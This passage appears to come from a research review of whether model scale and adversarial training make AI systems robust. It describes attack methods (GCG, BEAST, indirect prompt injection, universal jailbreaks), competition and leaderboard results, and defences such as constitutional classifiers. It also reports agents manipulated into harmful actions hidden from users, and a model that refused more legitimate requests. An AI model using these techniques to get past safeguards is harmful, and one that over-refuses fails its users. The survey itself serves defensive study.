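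Much of this agreement comes from the pictures themselves. The team judged that 727 of the 2,629 no longer clearly showed the object in the original label. In some of them, the attack had made the picture look like a different object, and most people made the same mistake as the classifier. With the 727 pictures removed, the classifier's accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. The 90% ceiling is therefore partly a flaw in the test, because even a classifier that saw exactly what people see would not reach 100%.

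People still outperform the best classifier by about 17 percentage points on the valid pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that closing this gap by scaling alone would take about 10<sup>30</sup> operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available. That is up to a billion times as much computation as their own best classifier used, so the estimate depends on a trend holding far outside the range they tested. The comparison also favors people, since the attacks targeted the classifier and not the human eye. Even so, the study gives little support to the view that size alone will solve the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress needs more efficient training algorithms and better network designs.

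Results on a harder collection of photographs, ImageNet, are more encouraging. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) describe a classifier with about a billion parameters, trained adversarially throughout on some 5 billion examples. It reached 71% accuracy under attack, more than 10 percentage points above earlier work. The attacker could change each colour value only half as much as in the CIFAR-10 test, so the two figures are not comparable. The improvement came from scaling up adversarial training, which fits the third position.

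### Size and adversarial training in language models

Howe and colleagues ran the most systematic experiments on language models. They tested ten Pythia models with about 8 million to 12 billion parameters. These models are weak by current standards, but all were trained on the same text in the same way, so they differ mainly in size. They also tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, which are more capable and were trained on far more text.

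Most of the experiments turned the models into classifiers that choose between two answers. The models had to detect spam, tell positive film reviews from negative ones, pick the more helpful or the more harmless of two conversations, check whether two passwords matched, and say which of two words was longer. An attack succeeded if it made a model wrongly answer a question that the model had previously got right. This definition avoids arguments about what counts as a harmful reply and separates a lack of robustness from a lack of ability.

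All three attacks added a short string of *tokens* (words or fragments of words) to the text. One tried random tokens until a string worked. The strongest, *greedy coordinate gradient* (GCG), used the model's internal calculations to find promising replacements for single tokens, tested them, kept the best and repeated. The third, BEAST, built a string one token at a time, keeping the seven most promising versions at each step. The added string usually looked like gibberish that a person would have ignored.

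Without adversarial training, the effect of model size on robustness depended on the task. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. On the word-length comparison task, size made no difference to robustness. The Qwen2.5 results were similarly mixed.

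Chance also had a large effect on robustness. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), which reports the project's early results, compared copies of the same model saved at slightly different points near the end of its initial training. The difference in robustness between such copies, or between runs with different random seeds, could exceed the effect of doubling the model's size, and sometimes of increasing it tenfold. Ordinary training apparently finds many solutions that do equally well on normal text, only some of which happen to be robust.

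The attacker's side of the experiment was much more predictable. If *p* is the probability that an attack succeeds and κ is the compute it uses, the results roughly followed

*p* / (1 − *p*) = *c* × κ<sup>*a*</sup>

where *c* and *a* are constants for a given model and task. If *a* were 0.5, for example, an attacker with a 10% success rate could raise it to about 18% by using four times as much compute. Larger models often had a smaller *a*, so each increase in compute helped the attacker less, but there were exceptions.

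Adversarial training then made models of every size much more robust. In each round, the team attacked the current model, added 200 new attacked examples to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attacks' success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. Accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved.

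Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more compute that they used more in total. Relative to where they started, they improved no faster than small models, so a larger model that started out more robust kept its lead without extending it.

Size helped most clearly when the attack changed. The team trained models to resist adversarial strings at the end of the text, then tested them with the strings inserted 90% of the way through. Larger models kept most of their robustness, while some small ones hardly benefited from their training. When the strings came at the beginning, no model of any size was reliably robust. The repaired versions of KataGo were similarly vulnerable to new kinds of ring. Adversarial training seems to protect larger models against a wider range of attacks, but in these experiments a fairly simple change to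 the attack could still defeat them.

### How attack costs grow with defence costs

Both sides benefit from more compute, so the outcome depends on how fast the cost of an attack rises as the defender spends more. Suppose that

*A* = *k* × *D*<sup>*s*</sup>

where *D* is the compute that the defender spends on adversarial training, *A* is the compute an attacker needs to reach a fixed success rate, and *k* and *s* are constants. The table shows what happens if the defender spends 100 times as much.

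| Exponent *s* | Cost of a successful attack | Attack cost as a share of defence cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 times higher | Falls to a tenth |
| 0.9 | 63 times higher | Falls to about 63% |
| 1 | 100 times higher | Stays the same |
| 1.2 | 251 times higher | Rises to 2.5 times its old value |

With an exponent of 0.5, a defender needs 10,000 times as much compute to make attacks take 100 times as much. An attacker with fixed compute would eventually have to give up, but one whose compute grows in proportion to the defender's would need a shrinking share of it for each attack.

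Howe and colleagues estimated how much compute GCG needed to succeed 2% of the time. For every model size they studied, the exponent relating attack compute to defense compute was below 1, so attackers gained if both sides doubled their compute. The exponent was even lower when the attacker used a method the model had not been trained against. The paper shows these exponents as slopes on graphs and does not give a single value.

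An earlier account of the same project, Gleave's October 2024 talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, was slightly more favourable to the defender. Gleave said that doubling the compute for adversarial training also doubled the compute needed for an attack, which means an exponent of about 1. An exponent a little below 1 would fit both descriptions. In Go, attacks on KataGo continued to need about a tenth of the compute used to train it, which also suggests a value near 1, but KataGo's training compute less than doubled over that period.

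The difference between an exponent of 0.9 and an exponent of 1 matters more as compute increases. If defenders used a million times as much compute, attackers would need a million times as much with an exponent of 1, about 250,000 times as much with 0.9, and only 1,000 times as much with 0.5. The published data are too limited to show which of these values applies to any system in use.

Gleave also pointed out that defence took orders of magnitude more compute than attack in absolute terms, but the attack figure is for a single input. A developer does adversarial training once, and the resulting model resists every later attempt, while GCG has to start again for each new text. An attacker would have to run it up to a million times to get a million spam messages through, but only once to get a single dangerous answer from a chatbot.

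The exponents so far describe a model of fixed size. Howe and colleagues found that, for a given amount of adversarial training compute, larger models took more compute to attack, which corresponds to a larger *k*. Suppose *s* is 0.5, and a developer uses 100 times as much compute for adversarial training and also switches to a larger model for which *k* is 10 times higher. The attacker then needs 10 × 10 = 100 times as much compute, so the ratio of attack compute to defence compute stays the same. If *k* kept rising fast enough, attacks would eventually take more compute than defences, which is why the team is cautiously optimistic about much larger models. However, part of the increase in *k* arises because each step of an attack runs the larger model, which takes more compute even if the model is no harder to fool.

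### Results from 2026

The more recent *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures attacks by the compute they need instead of their success rate after a fixed number of attempts. In its comparison of Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, the benefit of size differed between the two attacks used, GCG and JailBroken, so a trend measured with one type of attack may not hold for another. The study presents this result as consistent with the finding by Howe and colleagues that size alone does not reliably improve robustness, whereas more compute predictably helps the attacker.

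*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found no statistically significant relationship between size and robustness across seven language models. This is weak evidence against a relationship, because the correlation was fairly strong (0.64 in absolute value) and even a real effect could easily fail a significance test with only seven models. The models also differed in design and training. Llama-3.1-8B was the most vulnerable model under one method of judging the answers and Mistral-7B under another, which is a serious problem for scaling studies of chatbots. The classifier experiments avoid this problem because their right answers are unambiguous.

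Newer commercial models do not always resist attacks better than older ones either, as *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports for three models from Anthropic. None of these results tests Howe and colleagues' more hopeful prediction, which is about much larger models that have all had the same kind of adversarial training.

Using more computation when a model answers can also make it more robust. Zaremba and colleagues let two of OpenAI's reasoning models reason for longer, without any adversarial training, and the success rate of many attacks fell towards zero. The longer reasoning helped most on tasks with a clear right answer. When the model had to decide whether a request was harmful, attackers could often find a wording that its rules did not clearly forbid. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really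 Help Robustness?*, found a similar benefit in smaller open models, but longer reasoning made models less robust when the intermediate steps were exposed. According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), the extra computation helps most in models that are already fairly robust, so it is more a supplement to adversarial training than a replacement for it.

### Predictions for much larger models

The largest language model that Howe and colleagues tested had 14 billion parameters, and the largest that they adversarially trained had about 12 billion. Predicting the behaviour of far larger models requires assuming that the trends continue, but one trend changed direction between two versions of the project. The early account, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, reported that training against random tokens protected models from GCG only if they had more than about 100 million parameters, and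 it raised the possibility of other sudden changes at larger sizes. In a similar test for the later paper, small models benefited more than large ones. It is therefore very uncertain whether the trends would continue over another factor of 100 in size.

Larger models may also be vulnerable to attacks that do not work on small ones. For instance, a model that cannot decode a cipher is immune to harmful requests written in that cipher. Howe and colleagues mention an attack that fills a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour. It works better as the prompt gets longer, so only models that can read very long prompts are vulnerable to its strongest form. An experiment that applies the same three attacks to every model would miss weaknesses that come with new abilities.

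The measured compute for an attack is also only an upper limit on what an attacker needs, as it is in Go. GCG dates from 2023, and a better method could reduce the compute needed to attack every model in these experiments. Defenses could improve as well. Howe and colleagues note that GCG is an inefficient way to produce training examples, and that companies can combine adversarial training with separate filters on a model's inputs and outputs. Progress in attacks or defenses could change the exponent and doesn't depend on model size.

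Finally, the experiments hold the attacker's goal fixed. Getting a spam message past a small classifier is worth little to an attacker, while a model that can do expert work or operate other software is a much more valuable target. Gleave suggested that this could cancel out the benefit of size, because attackers would be willing to spend more on models that are harder to break.

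## Attack records of deployed language models

The scaling experiments on language models used fairly small models with no outside protection. Commercial assistants are far more capable, and their developers add safeguards such as training to refuse harmful requests and separate programs that screen inputs and outputs. People attack these systems in two main ways. A *jailbreak* gets a model to provide something its developer wants it to refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. An *indirect prompt injection* hides an attacker's instructions in something the model reads for its user, such as an email or a web page.

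### Two public competitions

In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, held a public competition to attack 22 models from eight developers. The models acted as *agents*, meaning they could use simulated tools to shop, handle records and so on. Each of the 44 scenarios had a rule the agent was supposed to follow. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, that more than 62,000 of these (3.4%) succeeded, and that every model failed at least once in every scenario.

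The organisers then ran 4,700 of the best attacks against 19 models, some too new to have been in the competition. One attempt per scenario made the models break the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attempts per scenario, most models failed in nearly all scenarios.

More capable models were only slightly more robust. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares the models' robustness with their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The scores account for about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). GPT-4.5 was roughly ten times the size of GPT-4o and clearly more capable, but not correspondingly harder to attack. Longer reasoning did not consistently improve robustness.

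A second competition, in late 2025, set attackers a harder task. They had to make the agent take a harmful action without giving its user any sign that something was wrong. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation between GPQA scores and attack success was −0.31, which again means that capability accounts for about 10% of the variation. With only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so more capable models could be much less vulnerable or even slightly more vulnerable.

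A low attack success rate offers little protection against a persistent attacker. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 138 attempts for a 50% chance of beating the most robust model, and eight for the least robust. In practice, the chance of success varies by scenario. Nobody beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, so it was harder to attack than its average suggests in some scenarios and easier in others.

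Successful attacks accumulated at a roughly constant rate throughout the competition. If exploitable failures are a passing stage, successful attacks should eventually become rarer, but the competition lasted only three weeks, and participants often reused attacks that had worked. One attack, with minor changes, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. The number of successes is therefore a poor measure of how many separate weaknesses the models had. Gray Swan has since made the competition a regular event, with rounds through August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), so later results may show a trend.

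### Defences against attackers who adapt

Researchers who publish a defence often test it only on known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences, which ranged from extra instructions in the prompt to training on examples of attacks. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. On one benchmark, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two of the defences, while adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

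As with the repaired versions of KataGo, resistance to old attacks did not reliably predict resistance to new ones. But Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power and did not measure how little would have sufficed. They also tested each defence separately, whereas companies combine several. The results discredit the original tests, but they don't show that a well-protected commercial system can be broken with little computing power.

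*BrowseSafe++* (2026) found a similar difference for seven web-browsing agents built on commercial and other recent models. On 1,024 tasks, the original injections succeeded 0.5% to 4% of the time. When the attacker had up to 64 attempts per task and could revise the injection after each failure, the success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% against the other five. Some of this increase comes from having more attempts, but the fixed test also misleadingly ranked GPT-5.5 as safer than Sonnet 5 (0.5% against 2.1%). Both models were much harder to manipulate into changing something, such as a setting or a record, than into giving a false answer. Attacks aimed at such changes succeeded 8% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 29% against GPT-5.5.

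### How long a break takes an expert

The UK institute measures robustness by the time its specialists need to find a *universal jailbreak*, one that works on a wide range of harmful requests. By the end of 2025 it had found one for every system it had tested. In tests concerning biological weapons, an expert needed only 10 minutes to find one for a leading model, because a publicly known weakness still worked. Finding one for another leading model, released six months later, required a new attack and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as much effort.

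This is the clearest published sign that the best-protected models have become harder to break, but it compares only two systems, so it does not establish a general rate of improvement. Seven hours is not long for an attacker with the right skills. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the institute had recently got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. That test covered a different subject, so the two times are not directly comparable.

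### What constitutional classifiers bought

Anthropic's *constitutional classifiers* are separate models that screen conversations for dangerous content. They learn from artificial examples based on a written set of rules, the "constitution". Anthropic described the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), after thousands of hours of testing. That version needed 23% more computation than the unprotected model and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic.

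Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared an updated form of that system with three successors. They paid people to look for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They counted a break as high-risk if it worked on more than five of the questions and produced at least half as much relevant detail as an unprotected model.

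| System | Attempts | High-risk breaks | Breaks per million attempts | Share of ordinary traffic refused | Added computing (earlier system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads questions and answers together | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 0.036% | 28 |
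| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final version adds so little computation because its first check uses signals from inside the protected model. In about 1,736 hours of testing, testers found one high-risk break, which took 30 hours to find. They found no method that worked on all eight questions. Against the earlier classifiers, four methods had worked on all eight, and each took an average of 27 hours to find.

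The saving in computation is clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. At the earlier system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk breaks on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. Paid volunteers may also miss attacks that specialists can find. Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system in the third row, using automated tools and considerable effort.

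The final version refused 0.05% of requests, about a third less than the 0.073% refused by the updated form of the earlier system. Comparing 0.05% with the earlier figure of 0.38% therefore overstates the drop in refusals. These rates include correct refusals, so the final version wrongly refused at most about one request in 2,000.

A successful attack can also make the model less capable. Two attacks that got past the earlier classifiers reduced Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other. Cunningham and colleagues were worried by this variation because an attacker might find a method that does less damage.

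### Flagship models in 2026

Most developers test only their own models, using their own methods. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a FAR.AI study, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), including Gleave and Pelrine, ran the same attacks on the flagship models of four companies. They combined 67 mostly well-known techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 chosen by an experienced attacker. They called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

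| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

These attacks were neither new nor tailored to a particular model, so the high counts are strong evidence of weakness. The zero counts are weaker evidence of strength because Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target, which they acknowledge can be especially effective against the most robust models. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind told WIRED that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, since some jailbreaks are more serious than others.

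Both companies with no recorded failures have since released stronger models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes the improvement to new training methods aimed at robustness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, and says that the classifiers still block some harmless requests, though fewer than when Fable 5 came out. These are the companies' own assessments, and neither gives the hours or money that an outside attacker would need.

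### Separating capability from safeguards

Newer models are usually both more capable and better protected, so if they are harder to attack, it is unclear which change was responsible. Comparisons between large and small models have the same problem. For example, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) found leading commercial models much more robust than small open-source ones, but the commercial models had also received more safety training. Comparisons that hold one of the two factors roughly fixed are more informative.

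| Roughly the same | Different | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Subject of the harmful request | 5 hours to break on biological weapons, 10 minutes on other subjects |
| GPQA score (about 85%) | Developer and training | Injections succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4.8% against Kimi K2 |
| Developer and model family | Capability | 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% for Haiku 4.5 |
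| Developer | Version | Grok 4.5 had more universal jailbreaks than Grok 4.3 in the random test |

The first comparison is the most informative because it involves a single model. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Davies, who leads the UK institute's team of attackers, reports a thirtyfold difference between two kinds of request to that model, so general capability cannot explain the difference. Developers have put the most work into protecting against biological misuse, but part of the difference may come from the subject itself, since requests with few harmless uses are easier to block without annoying ordinary users.

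The change from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5 also suggests that robustness depends on where a developer directs its effort. Ten of the expert-chosen attacks were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. If greater capability generally improved robustness, more than one area should have improved.

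Within the Claude family, robustness rose with capability, from Haiku to Sonnet to Opus. Amazon's Nova models followed the same pattern. Models in a family share much of their training, so this is the best evidence from deployed systems that capability helps. But companies do not publish how much safety training each model receives, and they may give the most to their flagships. A model does not need to be large to score well. In *aiXamine* (2026), an open model with 27 billion parameters scored 99.5 out of 100 for resistance to jailbreaks, slightly ahead of both Claude 4.5 and a 122-billion-parameter model from its own family. Most of that test used standard attacks, so a high score does not establish resistance to adaptive ones.

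Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Mythos, which only approved users can access directly, has looser safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Testing both with the same attacks would therefore isolate the effect of the safeguards. Anthropic's results for Mythos are hard to reconcile with the idea that more capable models are generally more robust. Mythos was the company's most robust model so far on an outside test of prompt injection, but it responded badly to simple harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

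The two factors can also reinforce each other. Classifiers are language models too, and Cunningham and colleagues got theirs to use less compute partly by building them on a newer model. In the controlled experiments, training against attacks protected larger models from a wider range of attacks than it did smaller ones. Capability can also help attackers if a model can interpret disguised requests that a weaker monitor misses.

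The evidence suggests that the large improvements came mostly from dedicated safeguards. The UK institute also concludes this, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that the classifier affects robustness more than the model it protects does. Capability may make a smaller contribution, but the tests include too few models to measure it.

### Where the comparison with games breaks down

As with KataGo, the attacker can adapt to a system that does not change between attempts. But the results for language models look much more like an ordinary ranking of defences than a non-transitive loop. KataGo's adversary loses to players far weaker than KataGo, whereas attacks that work on the most robust language model usually work on less robust ones too. In the rerun by Dziemian and colleagues, attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while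 none of the attacks taken from the open model Qwen3 VL succeeded against Opus.

"Superhuman" is also harder to define for a chatbot than for a Go program. The UK institute found that the best models scored up to 60% higher than experts with PhDs on open-ended biology questions. But knowing biology and resisting manipulation are different skills, whereas Go programs use the same skill to win ordinary games and to survive attacks. None of these studies tried the attacks on human assistants, so they do not show whether a person in the model's position would have done better.

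People can disagree about whether a jailbreak succeeded, whereas the rules of Go decide who won. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its release, and that Anthropic replied that the result was not a real jailbreak. Automatic scoring also makes errors. Timm and colleagues checked their automatic scores against human judgements and found that the scoring had missed 24% of the successful attacks and counted 2% of the failed ones as successes.

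Optimal play in Go would be impossible to exploit, but chatbots have no known equivalent. A chatbot that refused every request would be impossible to jailbreak but useless. Many questions about chemistry or computer security have both harmless and harmful uses, so developers have to balance the risk of answering harmful requests against the risk of refusing harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic found that it also refused more legitimate ones. This trade-off can improve from one model to the next. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones.

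Companies have a large advantage over a frozen Go program because they can respond during an attack by watching for suspicious activity, fixing weaknesses once they discover them and banning the people responsible. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk. Competitions let people make thousands of attempts without such consequences, so they probably make attacks look easier than they are for an outsider the company is trying to stop. An attacker can still open new accounts or move to a less protected model. Developers lose this advantage altogether when they publish a model's weights, because users can then remove its refusal training and switch off any filters. Davies estimates that open-weight models are 15 times easier to break than closed ones.
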